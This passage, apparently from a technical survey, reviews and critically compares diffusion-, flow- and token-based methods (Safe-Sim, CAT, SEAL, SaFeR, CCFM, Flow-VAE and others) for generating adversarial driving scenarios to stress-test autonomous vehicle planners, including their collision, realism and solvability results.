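where λₜ and λ_d set how quickly the term fades with time and distance. The cost is lowest when the vehicles are about to meet, so a car crossing the ego vehicle's path can score better than a nearer one driving alongside. Raising the weight of this term from 0 to 2 increased the collision rate from 48.2 to 60.7 per cent. Those figures match 27 and 34 collisions in 56 scenes.

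The speed term, J_v, applies only when the two vehicles are close, and penalises departures from a chosen difference between their speeds. Chang and colleagues tried targets of −2, 0 and 2 metres per second and obtained average differences of 0.90, 1.26 and 1.94. The average difference rises with the target, but by much less, because the planner also changes its speed in response.

J_route penalises a vehicle for straying from its route by more than a set margin. (The printed formula takes an absolute value that would also penalise a vehicle for staying exactly on its route, which contradicts the accompanying description.) CTG's rule against leaving the road did not penalise driving on the wrong side of the street. J_Gauss keeps the other vehicles apart. It measures the gaps along a vehicle's heading and to its side separately, so the protected zone can be longer than it is wide, like a car.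 Without J_route and J_Gauss, collisions became more common but more attackers left the road.

All the distances require a forecast of where the ego vehicle will go. Safe-Sim gets this forecast from the same diffusion model that drives the other vehicles and, unlike STRIVE, does not fit the forecast to the real planner. The attacker therefore aims at the path a typical driver from the training data might take, and it corrects its aim every half second.

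### Starting from a hand-made collision

Guidance gives little control over the type of collision. To choose the type, Chang and colleagues write simple rules that produce a collision path, then use the diffusion model to make that path more natural, a method they call *partial diffusion*.

Safe-Sim uses the rules to look for a point where the centre lines of the two vehicles' lanes cross. It then sets an acceleration that brings the attacker to that point at the right moment and, optionally, an offset to one side of the lane. Arriving slightly earlier or later changes which part of the ego vehicle is hit. Safe-Sim converts the path into actions, adds noise at the level for step γK (K = 100), and denoises from there with guidance. It builds a new proposal each time the vehicles replan.

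With γ = 0, the hand-made path stays as it is. With γ = 1, it undergoes the full noising process and little of it should survive. The values in between are meant to trade the user's control against resemblance to the training data. The supplement gives these results:

| Noise ratio γ | Collisions (%) | Squared distance from proposal (m²) | Attacker's peak lateral acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
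| 0 | 26.8 | 3.1 | 17.5 |
| 0.2 | 14.6 | 20.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.4 | 17.1 | 19.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 9.8 | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 12.2 | 22.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 14.6 | 35.6 | 1.8 |
| No partial diffusion | 7.4 | 33.4 | 2.2 |

The unaltered proposals cause the most collisions, but their acceleration of 17.5 m/s² is about 1.8 g, and ordinary tyres lose their grip at around 1 g. A noise ratio of 0.2 is enough to bring the acceleration down to that of normal driving. This ratio keeps about 95 per cent of the proposal's strength on a standard cosine noise schedule and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3 in normalised units. The denoiser apparently removes the violent swerves but keeps much of the intended manoeuvre.

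In this test, the expected trade-off hardly appears as γ varies between 0.2 and 0.8. The path does not move steadily further from the proposal, and the collision rates correspond to 4 to 7 collisions in 41 scenes, which is too few to rank the settings. Partial diffusion spreads the points of impact more widely, which is useful to a tester who wants different collisions from the same scene.

### The comparison with STRIVE and DiffScene

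Chang and colleagues compared three methods on nuScenes, with STRIVE's rule-based planner driving the ego vehicle. They used STRIVE's published code and wrote their own version of DiffScene. The earlier figure of 36.4 per cent for STRIVE comes from this test.

| Method | Collisions with the attacker (%) | Attackers leaving the road (%) | Realism distance | Run time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-Sim | 43.2 | 11.4 | 0.38 | 104.5 |
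| STRIVE | 36.4 | 11.4 | 0.85 | 427.2 |
| DiffScene | 18.2 | 9.0 | 0.52 | 105.4 |

Safe-Sim's clearest advantages over STRIVE are its speed and its realism distance, which covers all vehicles except the ego vehicle. The collision rates are consistent with 19, 16 and 8 collisions in 44 scenes. If the test set was that small, Safe-Sim produced collisions in only three more scenes than STRIVE. The two methods tied on how often attackers left the road, although the paper describes Safe-Sim as better on every measure.

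The paper also presents Safe-Sim's low relative speed at impact as an advantage, with an average of −0.12 metres per second against STRIVE's 5.52. Relative speed here is the ego vehicle's speed minus the attacker's, so an average near zero can hide hard impacts if the ego vehicle runs into slow cars in some scenes and is hit by fast cars in others.

DiffScene was running in a very different setting from its original one. Xu and colleagues designed it for CARLA, a driving simulator with artificial towns, and tested it on drivers trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards by trial and error. DiffScene generates the attacker's whole trajectory in a single denoising pass. Its objective rewards getting close to the ego vehicle, hitting it, and stopping it from finishing its route, for example by blocking the road. Another term keeps the attacker near a typical driving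 speed. The low collision rate is evidence of how one adaptation of DiffScene performed in recorded traffic, but weaker evidence of how DiffScene performs in its own simulator.

None of the three rates measures how many collisions the planner could have avoided. Safe-Sim has no equivalent of the solution search that STRIVE uses for this purpose. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the ego vehicle is not at fault in some of their collisions, and that the attacker sometimes hits a bystander before reaching the ego vehicle.

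### Five planners

A second experiment tested five planners in intersection scenes with an attacker chosen in advance. The behaviour cloning planner is a network that copies recorded drivers. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) also controls nuPlan's reactive cars. The lane-graph planner is the rule-based one from STRIVE. BITS combines a learned choice of goal with a learned driving policy, and PDM-Closed won the 2023 nuPlan planning challenge.

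| Planner | Collisions with the attacker (%) | Collisions with other vehicles (%) | Realism distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 38.8 | 37.3 | 0.79 |
| IDM | 49.3 | 58.2 | 0.78 |
| Lane-graph | 34.3 | 37.3 | 0.57 |
| BITS | 16.4 | 19.4 | 0.79 |
| PDM-Closed | 26.9 | 50.7 | 0.86 |

Chang and colleagues explain IDM's high rate by noting that it responds mainly to vehicles in or near its own lane, so it can fail to react to a car coming from the side. This explanation is believable, and it is the kind of result a tester wants.

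The third column is harder to explain. Four of the five planners hit bystanders more often than they hit the attacker, almost twice as often in the case of PDM-Closed. A planner may swerve or brake to escape the attacker and hit someone else, which would count as a success for the test. Bystanders may also drive into the ego vehicle because the traffic model is imperfect. Running the same scenes without an attacker would help separate these causes, but the paper reports no such run.

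The realism distances are also much worse than the 0.38 in the first comparison. Even with the same kind of lane-graph planner, the distance is 0.57. The second experiment used different scenes and chose the attacker differently, so a single realism figure does not describe Safe-Sim in general.

### Learning what leads to a collision

Safe-Sim's distance and time formulas cannot predict whether a move that is harmless now will trap the ego vehicle three seconds later. *AdvDiffuser* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with a network trained to predict collisions.

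AdvDiffuser has a traffic model much like STRIVE's, but generates the latent vectors by diffusion. Xie and colleagues found that diffusing whole trajectories instead gave far less realistic traffic. *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (2025) also uses diffusion to generate latent vectors.

The second network estimates the total future reward of a latent vector. The reward is positive for a collision with the ego vehicle and negative for crashes among bystanders or leaving the road. To train this reward network, the researchers pick random vehicles from recordings to play the ego vehicle, and the traffic model generates the movements of the rest. During denoising, the gradient of the estimated reward replaces Safe-Sim's −∇J. To attack a new planner, the researchers adjust only the reward network. In their tests, this raised the collision rate for every new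 planner within 90 steps of interaction.

On nuScenes, against a rule-based planner, AdvDiffuser caused collisions in 11.0 per cent of scenes, compared with 10.3 for STRIVE and 18.5 for AdvSim. Replaying the unaltered recordings produced collisions in 8.5 per cent, so the learned reward added only about 2.6 percentage points. Xie and colleagues ran STRIVE and AdvSim for only 20 rounds, compared with 200 in the STRIVE paper, so the comparison probably understates what STRIVE can do.

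AdvDiffuser is faster than STRIVE and AdvSim, which have to run the planner repeatedly. It generates traffic more than ten times a second, fast enough for a live simulation. Fewer of its bystanders also crashed into each other.

Xie and colleagues also ask whether an attack works better on planners that resemble the attacker's own model. AdvDiffuser caused collisions in 20.2 per cent of scenes when its own unguided diffusion model drove the ego vehicle, compared with 11.0 per cent for the rule-based planner. They attribute such differences to the attacker forecasting similar planners more accurately.

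The evidence for this is mixed. Two other learned planners, SimNet and TrafficSim, also crashed more often than the rule-based one under the same attack, with collision rates of 19.0 and 17.1 per cent. STRIVE, which searches the latent space of a TrafficSim-like model, did worse against TrafficSim than against the other two learned planners. Much of the gap may exist only because these learned planners drive less safely.

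### Faster generation and forced contact

*Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (Phoolari, Kara and colleagues, 2026) tries to shorten the long chain of denoising steps by starting closer to the end. A network trained on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset predicts several futures for each vehicle, and the method compresses each one into 32 numbers. Denoising then starts from noise centred on the average prediction.

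This resembles partial diffusion, with learned proposals in place of hand-made collisions. The average of a left turn and a right turn can be a poor guide, but the starting noise also spreads wider when the proposals disagree. For attacks, Phoolari and colleagues alternate between improving the attacker's move and the ego vehicle's escape, so the attack is optimized against an ego vehicle that tries to get away. If the attack becomes too strong, the scenario may no longer be solvable.

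Other researchers replace diffusion with *flow matching*, in which a network learns the velocity that carries a sample from noise to data. *RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to predict the average velocity over the whole path. It can then generate a complete sequence of actions from noise in one network evaluation, while its diffusion baselines need 100. Afterwards, it uses 30 gradient steps to move selected vehicles towards others and keep them on the road.

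RiskFlow took 48.6 seconds per scene, about half as long as CTG. The speedup is much smaller than a hundredfold because the guidance steps and the simulation still have to run. RiskFlow also matched recorded acceleration and jerk more closely than a diffusion version of the same system.

Its guidance, however, did little to raise the collision rate. With five controlled vehicles, 46 per cent of scenes contained a collision, compared with 44 per cent when the attack term was removed and 49 per cent when the map term was removed as well. Li and colleagues count collisions between any two vehicles, so these figures include crashes that do not involve the ego vehicle. The small differences show why an attack method needs to be compared with an unguided baseline.

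*CCFM* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, makes the collision compulsory wherever it can. It first scores each nearby vehicle for rear-end, side, cut-in and head-on collisions, based on how close the vehicle is, whether its position suits the collision and whether the lanes allow it. It then specifies the point of contact, the angle between the vehicles and the severity of the impact. After every flow step, an algorithm makes the smallest change to the attacker's actions that will make the predicted paths meet these conditions.

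CCFM places its hard constraint on the attack, not the prior, so it will produce unlikely behaviour if the planned collision requires it. In Safe-Sim, the denoiser can still smooth a path after most of the guidance. CCFM corrects the path towards a collision as its last operation, so the learned model cannot revise that correction.

The method is effective at causing crashes. Li and colleagues tested it on nuScenes over eight seconds with the lane-graph planner:

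| Method | Collisions (%) | Realism distance | Run time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFM | 46.4 | 0.78 | 123.0 |
| Safe-Sim | 25.8 | 0.63 | 128.9 |
| STRIVE | 20.8 | 0.83 | 466.3 |

About 84 per cent of CCFM's collisions were of the intended type. Its collision rate fell to 36.1 per cent against PDM, which suggests that a better planner can avoid some of the collisions. Li and colleagues did not separate avoidable from unavoidable collisions, so CCFM's higher collision rate does not necessarily make its tests more useful.

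They also added a collision term like Safe-Sim's to their own flow model. It raised the collision rate only from 8.2 to 10.2 per cent, while forced contact raised it to 46.4 per cent. This was a bare version of soft guidance, and the full Safe-Sim reached 25.8 per cent in the same study. A soft collision term seems to have little effect by itself, and much of Safe-Sim's effect may come from its other terms and from filtration.

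The rerun is also an outside check on Safe-Sim, which again beat STRIVE on collisions, realism distance and speed. STRIVE's realism distance hardly changed between the two studies, at 0.85 and 0.83, but Safe-Sim's rose from 0.38 to 0.63, which cut its advantage in realism by more than half.

### One model as planner and attacker

A diffusion model that generates plausible driving can also drive the ego vehicle. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses one model trained on nuPlan both to plan the ego vehicle's path and to generate the path of a chosen neighbour that acts as the attacker. Guidance steers the neighbour into a cut-in, a sudden stop or both in sequence.

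Pal and colleagues' time-to-collision term corrects a weakness in Safe-Sim's version. An attacker that aims at the ego vehicle's current position tends to lunge at it and leave it no time to react. Pal and colleagues instead compare the attacker's current position with the ego vehicle's predicted position a little later, so that the attacker moves to intercept. They apply guidance only in the late, low-noise steps of denoising.

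They tested an existing diffusion planner and their own variant of it in 25 scenes, hand-picked to suit a combined cut-in and braking attack. Under attack, the nuPlan score, which combines safety, progress and comfort on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 80.5 to 67.3 for the existing planner and from 84.7 to 54.0 for the variant. The rate of collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault rose from 4 per cent for both planners to 23 per cent for the existing one and 26 per cent for the variant. The variant scored higher in ordinary traffic but lost more points under attack, though the two had similar collision rates and the sample is small.

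Pal and colleagues report that neither planner tried to steer around the danger in the cut-in and braking scenes. Both relied on braking, which was not enough at intersections when another car was about to cross their path.

The planners and the attacker belong to the same family of models and learned from the same dataset, so they may share blind spots. Pal and colleagues call the planners independent black boxes, and the attacker has no access to their workings, but shared blind spots could still hide failures. This is an inference, since the study does not test it.

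A shared prior should not hide every fault, because the attacker has to produce only the threat, not the right response to it. Cut-ins and braking are common enough in recordings for the model to generate them, and they exposed the planners' failure to swerve. Faults are more likely to stay hidden when the threat itself is rare in the data, such as a car coming the wrong way down a one-way street. The planner would have had little chance to learn how to respond, and the attacker would seldom produce the situation that reveals this. Strong guidance might still force such a manoeuvre, but only if someone had thought to write an objective for it.

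AdvDiffuser's results do not settle the question, because a similar attacker may be better at hitting its target and still miss whole classes of danger. A direct test would be to attack the same planner with two models of the same design, one trained on the planner's own dataset and the other on recordings from elsewhere. The blind spot would be real if the second model exposed types of failure that the first never found.

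## SaFeR: choosing the attack from the most probable moves

An attack can also pick the most dangerous move from a list of moves the traffic model rates as likely, without using guidance or changing the model's output. The list is then a hard constraint, but how much it guarantees depends on its length and on whether each entry is a whole eight-second path or a half-second movement.

### CAT: one path out of 32

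Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) chose among whole paths in *CAT* (Closed-loop Adversarial Training). They wanted to train a driving policy, software that learns to steer and brake by trial and error, against attacks aimed at the policy's current weaknesses. Such training takes thousands of runs, but STRIVE needs minutes for each scene.

Write s for the scene, A for the adversary's future path and E for the ego vehicle's. If the ego vehicle reacts to the adversary but not the other way round, Bayes' rule gives

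P(E, A | collision, s) ∝ P(A | s) × P(E | A, s) × P(collision | E, A).

P(A | s) comes from DenseTNT, a forecasting network that assigns a probability to each possible destination. CAT uses 32 of DenseTNT's paths as candidates. For P(E | A, s), it uses the ego vehicle's last five drives through the scene, each weighted by its probability under the driving policy. The collision factor is 0.99ᵏ if the two vehicles first overlap at time step k, and zero if they never do. For each candidate, CAT multiplies the three factors for each drive and adds up the results over the five drives. The adversary then follows the candidate with the highest total.

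The negative logarithm of this product has the form of the general objective with λ = 1. The attack loss is infinite for paths that miss and varies little among paths that hit. At ten steps a second, a crash after eight seconds still scores 0.45, compared with almost 1 for an immediate crash. So CAT picks roughly the most probable candidate that would have hit the ego vehicle on its recent drives. Adaptive stress testing has a similar goal, to find the most probable failure, but CAT searches only 32 paths.

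The formula requires the ego vehicle's reaction to each candidate, but as a shortcut SaFeR uses the five drives, which were reactions to earlier attacks. The adversary also follows its chosen path to the end, whatever the planner does.

Zhang and colleagues compared CAT with STRIVE in 100 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The table shows the percentage that ended in a collision.

| Ego vehicle | Unaltered recordings | STRIVE | CAT |
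|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded path | 0 | 85 | 91 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 34 | 82 | 86 |
| Trained driving policy | 14 | 66 | 69 |

CAT's lead is only three to six scenes, but it took 3.3 seconds per scene, compared with 153 for STRIVE. The Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 34 scenes without any attack, so its crashes in 86 scenes under CAT cannot all be attributed to the attack.

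The speed made the training possible. A policy trained on CAT's attacks crashed in 13.4 per cent of unseen recordings, compared with 19.9 per cent for one trained on recordings alone. Under attack by CAT, the first policy crashed in 28.2 per cent of cases and the second in 43.3 per cent. The result on ordinary recordings is the fairer comparison, because in the other one CAT generated the attacks for both training and testing. When Zhang and colleagues prepared all the attacks in advance, the crash rate on recordings was 17.2 per cent, so updating the attacks as the policy improved helped.

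### SEAL: counting a forced swerve

CAT's score rewards contact. Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, kept the 32 DenseTNT candidates but also gave credit for making the ego vehicle brake hard or swerve. For each candidate, a network predicts the sum of two quantities:

exp(−d/8) and 1 − exp(−D/8).

Here d is the smallest distance between the vehicles, and D is the ego vehicle's deviation from its previous drive, summed over all time steps. SEAL averages the prediction over the ego vehicle's recent drives and picks the candidate with the highest score.

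The score does not include a candidate's probability, so the learned traffic prior affects the choice only by limiting it to the list of 32. The deviation term quickly approaches its maximum. An average departure of half a metre over 80 time steps already gives 0.99, so the term mostly separates attacks that disturb the ego vehicle from those that do not.

SEAL's adversary follows the chosen path and cannot react until shortly before the moment of greatest risk, when it switches to short manoeuvres learned from drives that ended in collisions or near misses. Stoler and colleagues call these manoeuvres human-like, which is doubtful because the drives came from a simulator in which the Intelligent Driver Model controlled every car.

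The ego vehicle completed its route slightly more often under SEAL's attacks than under CAT's, in 31.9 per cent of scenes compared with 29.6 per cent, and the average collision speed was lower, at 3.0 metres per second compared with 4.1. SEAL's milder attacks were better for training. On difficult real recordings, policies trained with SEAL succeeded 38 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those trained with CAT and 28 per cent for those trained without attacks. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) later replaced the scores of both methods with one based on real crashes.

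### SaFeR: 3,969 possible moves

*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shortens each entry on the list to half a second, so that the attacker can choose again as the planner reacts. It uses a next-token motion model with a vocabulary from *KiGRAS* (Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024). Each token combines one of 63 accelerations between −5 and 5 m/s² with one of 63 yaw rates (how fast the vehicle turns) between −1.5 and 1.5 radians per second, which gives 3,969 tokens. Neighbouring values are about 0.16 m/s² or 0.05 radians per second apart.

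A transformer gives every token a probability, based on the vehicle's past, the vehicles around it and the map. It computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts a fraction of one from the other, which is meant to cancel weight that would otherwise go to irrelevant vehicles and distant parts of the map. Cui and colleagues first checked the model on ordinary traffic from two datasets, then used it to attack.

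At each step, SaFeR keeps the attacker's 20 most probable tokens and uses the bicycle model to compute where each would take the attacker. It then picks the token that would bring the attacker nearest the ego vehicle, unless that would make a crash unavoidable.

Cui and colleagues derive the method from a product like CAT's, the probability of a collision given the token multiplied by the token's probability. The final rule uses the token's probability only to decide which tokens the attacker considers. Among those, the attacker would choose the twentieth most likely token, with a probability of 0.002, over the most likely, with a probability of 0.3, if the twentieth ended a centimetre closer.

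The rule also covers only the next half second. A car beside the ego vehicle may need to pull ahead before it can cut in, but the rule doesn't reward pulling ahead because it increases the distance between them.

### Leaving the ego vehicle a way out

To recognise unavoidable crashes, SaFeR uses a *feasibility value*, an idea it takes from Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*. For a state s of the two vehicles, it is

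V(s) = min over ego policies of max over future times t of h(sₜ),

where h is −1 while the vehicles are more than 0.3 metres apart and 16 once they are closer. If some way of driving keeps the ego vehicle clear, V is −1. If none does, V is 16. The states with V ≤ 0 form the *largest feasible region*.

The attacker's loss for a token is the distance to the ego vehicle if V ≤ 0 in the next state, and V + 50 if V > 0. The attacker therefore prefers a token that lets the ego vehicle avoid a crash over one that brings the two vehicles closer but makes a crash unavoidable. When all 20 tokens would make a crash unavoidable, the attacker chooses the one with the lowest V. If V were exact, collisions would happen mainly because the ego vehicle had missed its chance to escape.

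Nobody can try every possible ego policy, so Cui and colleagues trained a network to estimate V from 300,000 simulated interactions. The training penalises overestimates of a recorded action's value four times as heavily as underestimates. This pulls V towards the safest actions in the data, but perhaps not far enough. Suppose the actions recorded in similar states have values of either −1 (safe) or 16 (unsafe). With the paper's settings, the best-fitting V is zero or less only if at least 80 per cent of those actions were safe. If half were safe, V would be 2.4 and the state would count as hopeless. (Cui and colleagues do not make this calculation, and a real network also smooths across states.) Such an error would make SaFeR reject some solvable attacks.

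The estimate can also err the other way, because V depends on how the attacker continues, while the formula minimises only over the ego vehicle's actions. In two-thirds of the training interactions, the surrounding vehicles were ordinary simulated traffic, and in the rest Safe-Sim controlled the attacker. A more persistent attacker could block an escape that the estimate treats as available.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their feasible region changed with the training settings, and blame limited data. Cui and colleagues chose their settings for h by looking for an average V close to zero. They also show that the region of unavoidable crashes grows as the attacker's speed rises from 2 to 6 metres per second, which is sensible. Neither check compares V with crashes known to be avoidable or unavoidable.

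### Collisions and solutions

Cui and colleagues tested SaFeR in 1,000 scenes from the Waymo dataset and 1,000 from nuPlan. The *collision rate* is the share of scenes with a collision when the ego vehicle replays its recorded path. They measured the *solution rate* with DiffusionPlanner, a planner that can react, driving the ego vehicle instead. The comparison includes ReGentS, which adjusts paths using gradients, and Adv-BMT, which generates traffic in reverse.

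| Method | Collision rate, Waymo (%) | Solution rate, Waymo (%) | Collision rate, nuPlan (%) | Solution rate, nuPlan (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaFeR | 76.1 | 86.5 | 75.7 | 80.1 |
| Adv-BMT | 91.5 | 32.4 | 87.7 | 31.0 |
| ReGentS | 73.3 | 51.0 | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| Safe-Sim | 61.6 | 54.9 | 74.9 | 61.5 |
| FREA | 53.6 | 71.9 | 59.0 | 69.1 |

SaFeR had the highest solution rate on both datasets and the second-highest collision rate. Its attackers' speeds and accelerations also matched the recordings most closely, although Safe-Sim matched the accelerations almost as well.

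The paper calls these experiments closed loop, but the collision rate is measured against an ego vehicle that cannot react. It shows that the attacker can hit a moving target, but not that it can defeat a planner. The solution rate is the only figure here that involves a planner. A high rate means that the scenarios are solvable, but also that the planner rarely fails them. If the rate covers all the scenes, DiffusionPlanner got through 86.5 per cent of the Waymo attacks safely, so only about one attack in seven exposed a failure. A tester wants scenarios that are solvable in principle but that the planner under test still fails, and results from a single planner cannot show both.

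Adv-BMT's low solution rate does not establish Cui and colleagues' conclusion that most of its collisions are theoretically unavoidable, because a planner other than DiffusionPlanner might have escaped. DiffusionPlanner also supplied a third of the data used to train SaFeR's feasibility value. SaFeR may therefore have learned to leave the kind of escape that DiffusionPlanner can find, an advantage the other methods did not have.

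Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test fairness more directly in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. They compute the attack against an ego vehicle that has not yet reacted, then hold the attack fixed and compute a response, which may use information about the attacker only once the attack has begun. Each accepted scenario therefore comes with an escape that doesn't require knowing about the attack in advance, unlike some of the escapes that STRIVE's solution search found.

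The best evidence for SaFeR's feasibility rule is that switching it off on the Waymo scenes raised the collision rate only from 76.1 to 82.7 per cent but cut the solution rate from 86.5 to 52.7 per cent. The rule therefore reduced collisions slightly and made the scenes much easier for DiffusionPlanner to solve.

The length of the list mattered even more:

| Tokens allowed | Collision rate (%) | Solution rate (%) | Speed mismatch | Acceleration mismatch |
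|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.3 | 90.1 | 0.153 | 0.471 |
| 20 | 76.1 | 86.5 | 0.161 | 0.499 |
| 50 | 79.4 | 81.7 | 0.495 | 0.630 |
| 100 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 0.517 | 0.796 |

The mismatch columns give the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attackers' motion and the recordings, which is zero when the distributions are identical. Increasing the list from 10 tokens to 20 almost quadrupled the collision rate with little loss of realism. A further increase to 50 added few collisions and tripled the speed mismatch. Twenty is a good choice for these scenes. With a list of 10, a tester would have seen few collisions and might have wrongly credited the ego vehicle, as in the cut-in example where a hard limit hid the crash.

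### What the list leaves out

Twenty tokens out of 3,969 is about 0.5 per cent of the vocabulary. (This calculation and the ones that follow are not from the SaFeR paper.) Most tokens are absurd at any given moment, so keeping only twenty is less drastic than it sounds. Zhao and colleagues' model, which has the same vocabulary, reached a cross-entropy of 1.786 on recordings kept out of training. Assuming natural logarithms, it gave the recorded move a geometric mean probability of about 0.17, equivalent to choosing among six equally likely tokens. Twenty tokens therefore probably cover most of what drivers do from moment to moment, but they leave out moves that drivers seldom make, which a tester may have the most reason to try.

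The 20 tokens can also be very similar. A block of five neighbouring accelerations and four neighbouring yaw rates spans less than 1 m/s² and 0.2 radians per second, so the whole list may consist of versions of one manoeuvre. With twice as many values on each axis, a block of 20 tokens would cover about a quarter of that area. A limit on total probability would depend less on how finely the vocabulary is divided. Zhao and colleagues sampled from their model this way, keeping the most probable tokens until their probabilities added up to a set share.

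Lengthening the list of probable moves cannot add moves that the vocabulary lacks. Zhao and colleagues chose an acceleration range of ±5 m/s² because it generally covers normal driving, and their method replaces any harder braking in the recordings with the nearest token. Emergency braking goes well beyond this range. *Braking distance, friction and behaviour* (Greibe, 2007) reports average decelerations of 7.4 m/s² for ordinary drivers and 8.4 m/s² for professionals in trials on dry roads. *Decelerations for Vehicles with Anti-lock Brake Systems (ABS)* (Miller, King and colleagues, 2023) reports averages from 0.871 to 1.081 g, or about 8.5 to 10.6 m/s², in tests of 20 recent vehicles.

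A car travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 13 metres if it brakes at 7.4 m/s², the rate for Greibe's ordinary drivers, and in about 19 metres at 5 m/s², the hardest a SaFeR attacker can brake. An attacker braking that hard in front of the ego vehicle therefore leaves it about six metres more room than an ordinary driver would.

However, those drivers knew they were about to brake. According to *Why Do Drivers' Collision Avoidance Maneuvers Tend to Cause SUVs to Sideslip*, drivers who meet an unexpected obstacle brake at more than 4.5 m/s² but rarely at more than 6. The vocabulary therefore excludes a real but uncommon kind of stop. The upper limit on acceleration matters less, since a car accelerating at 5 m/s² reaches 100 kilometres an hour in under six seconds.

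### Sixteen unlikely moves in a row

In another respect the restriction is too loose, because it applies to each move separately. An eight-second attack at two moves a second contains 16 moves. If each move has a probability of 0.01, which is possible for a token among the 20 most probable, the whole path has a probability of 0.01¹⁶ = 10⁻³². If each move has a probability of 0.1, the path has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. Both paths satisfy the limit at every step, yet the first is 10¹⁶ times less likely than the second. These numbers are illustrative, not measurements of SaFeR's attacks.

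Any long path has a tiny probability, so a path's probability should be compared with that of ordinary driving over the same number of moves. At 0.17 per move, 16 moves of ordinary driving have a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹³. The path made of one-in-a-hundred moves is nearly 20 orders of magnitude less likely.

SaFeR's attacker can make a one-in-a-hundred move every half second, always towards the ego vehicle, whereas a human driver makes one occasionally. The model computes the next 20 tokens from a history that includes these moves, so odd behaviour can make further odd behaviour more probable.

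One of Cui and colleagues' examples is a parked car that pulls out in front of the ego vehicle, a hazard that STRIVE had trouble producing. Staying still is presumably the most likely token for a parked car, but a slight acceleration is close to it in the vocabulary. Once the car is creeping forward, a little more speed becomes likely too. These small steps can produce a useful test, but they could also add up to a path that no driver would take.

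A soft penalty on the whole path would be larger for the less probable path. The sum of −log p is about 74 for the path with probability 10⁻³² and 37 for the one with 10⁻¹⁶. CAT avoids the problem by giving each complete path a single probability, but its adversary cannot react. A tester could keep the 20-token list and also cap the sum of −log p over the whole attack. The attacker could still react and make a few unlikely moves, but not 16 in a row.

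## Flow-VAE: learning from recorded dangerous driving

STRIVE, Safe-Sim and SaFeR all start from a model of ordinary driving and add an attacker that tries to hit the ego vehicle. Real drivers seldom try to crash. They brake late or cut in without looking, and usually nobody is hurt. Gong and colleagues, at the self-driving company Waabi, therefore model dangerous driving directly, without an attacker. Their method, Flow-VAE, takes the opening of a scene and generates a continuation that resembles recorded near misses.

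Flow-VAE does not use the attack loss or λ from the general objective. It draws the motion x from p_S(x | s), a distribution that describes how traffic moves when a scene turns dangerous, and uses no planner's path. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* treats adversarial search and the generation of dangerous traffic as complementary strategies.

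### An autoencoder, then a flow

The first stage is a conditional variational autoencoder modelled on TrafficSim, so it closely resembles STRIVE's. Gong and colleagues train it on both ordinary and dangerous scenes. When they trained it only on dangerous scenes, the generated traffic matched the test recordings less closely in position, speed, acceleration and jerk, even though those recordings were also dangerous. They suggest that the model learns how background traffic behaves from the ordinary scenes.

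They then freeze the autoencoder and train a flow on dangerous scenes alone. Each scene supplies two latents. The prior network, which sees only the map and the past, gives Z₀. The encoder, which also sees what happened next, gives Z₁. A transformer learns a velocity v that carries the first distribution to the second, by minimising

∫₀¹ E ‖(Z₁ − Z₀) − v(Z_t, t)‖² dt, with Z_t = (1 − t)Z₀ + tZ₁.

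Here t measures progress along the flow, not time on the road. Z_t is a point on the straight line from Z₀ to Z₁, and Z₁ − Z₀ is the line's direction. Flow-VAE generates a scene by drawing a Z₀, following v in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1, and decoding the result.

This loss comes from Liu, Gong and Liu (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, who call the method *rectified flow*. It can start from any distribution, whereas RiskFlow starts from noise. They show that the best possible v is the average direction of all the lines through a point:

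v(z, t) = E[Z₁ − Z₀ | Z_t = z].

Samples that follow this v have the same distribution as Z_t at every t, so they end with the distribution of dangerous latents. A trained network only approximates this.

Suppose a latent is a single number, with a mean of 0 in ordinary scenes and 3 in dangerous ones, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. At t = 0, the average direction from a point z is 3 − z. One full step in that direction would move every sample to exactly 3, making all the dangerous scenes alike. Following v in small steps moves each z to z + 3, which keeps the standard deviation at 1.

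Gong and colleagues train the two stages separately because joint training was unstable, with the autoencoder's latents shifting while the flow was learning to reach them. The starting latents are only loosely "ordinary", since the prior network also learned from dangerous scenes and some of its samples are dangerous before the flow transforms them.

CCFM also uses flow matching, but Li and colleagues train its flow on general driving and then force its output to include a collision. Flow-VAE's flow generates the dangerous driving directly.

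### Setting the difficulty

A tester can stop the flow early, say at t = 0.5, and decode the latent at that point. Gong and colleagues call this a *partial flow* and propose using it to control test difficulty. In their examples, the traffic is ordinary at t = 0 and becomes dangerous by t = 1. On average, the generated paths move steadily closer to the dangerous recordings as t increases.

Halfway latents are distributed like averages of an ordinary latent and a dangerous one. The loss does not guarantee that such an average decodes to moderately dangerous driving. The average of a latent for staying in lane and one for cutting in might decode to a gentler cut-in or to a car that straddles the line. The halfway scenes may also be less varied. In the one-number example, their standard deviation is 0.71 instead of 1. Gong and colleagues give no near-miss rates for partial flows, so there is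 little evidence that this control works.

They measured a second control more fully. Rules label each training scene as ordinary, dangerous or very dangerous, based on the vehicles' motion and time-to-collision, and the flow receives this label as an input. Requesting a more dangerous label raised the near-miss rate from 28.1 to 34.3 and then to 50.0 per cent. Neither control lets the tester choose the manoeuvre or which vehicle causes the danger.

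### Five hundred real scenes and ten thousand scripted ones

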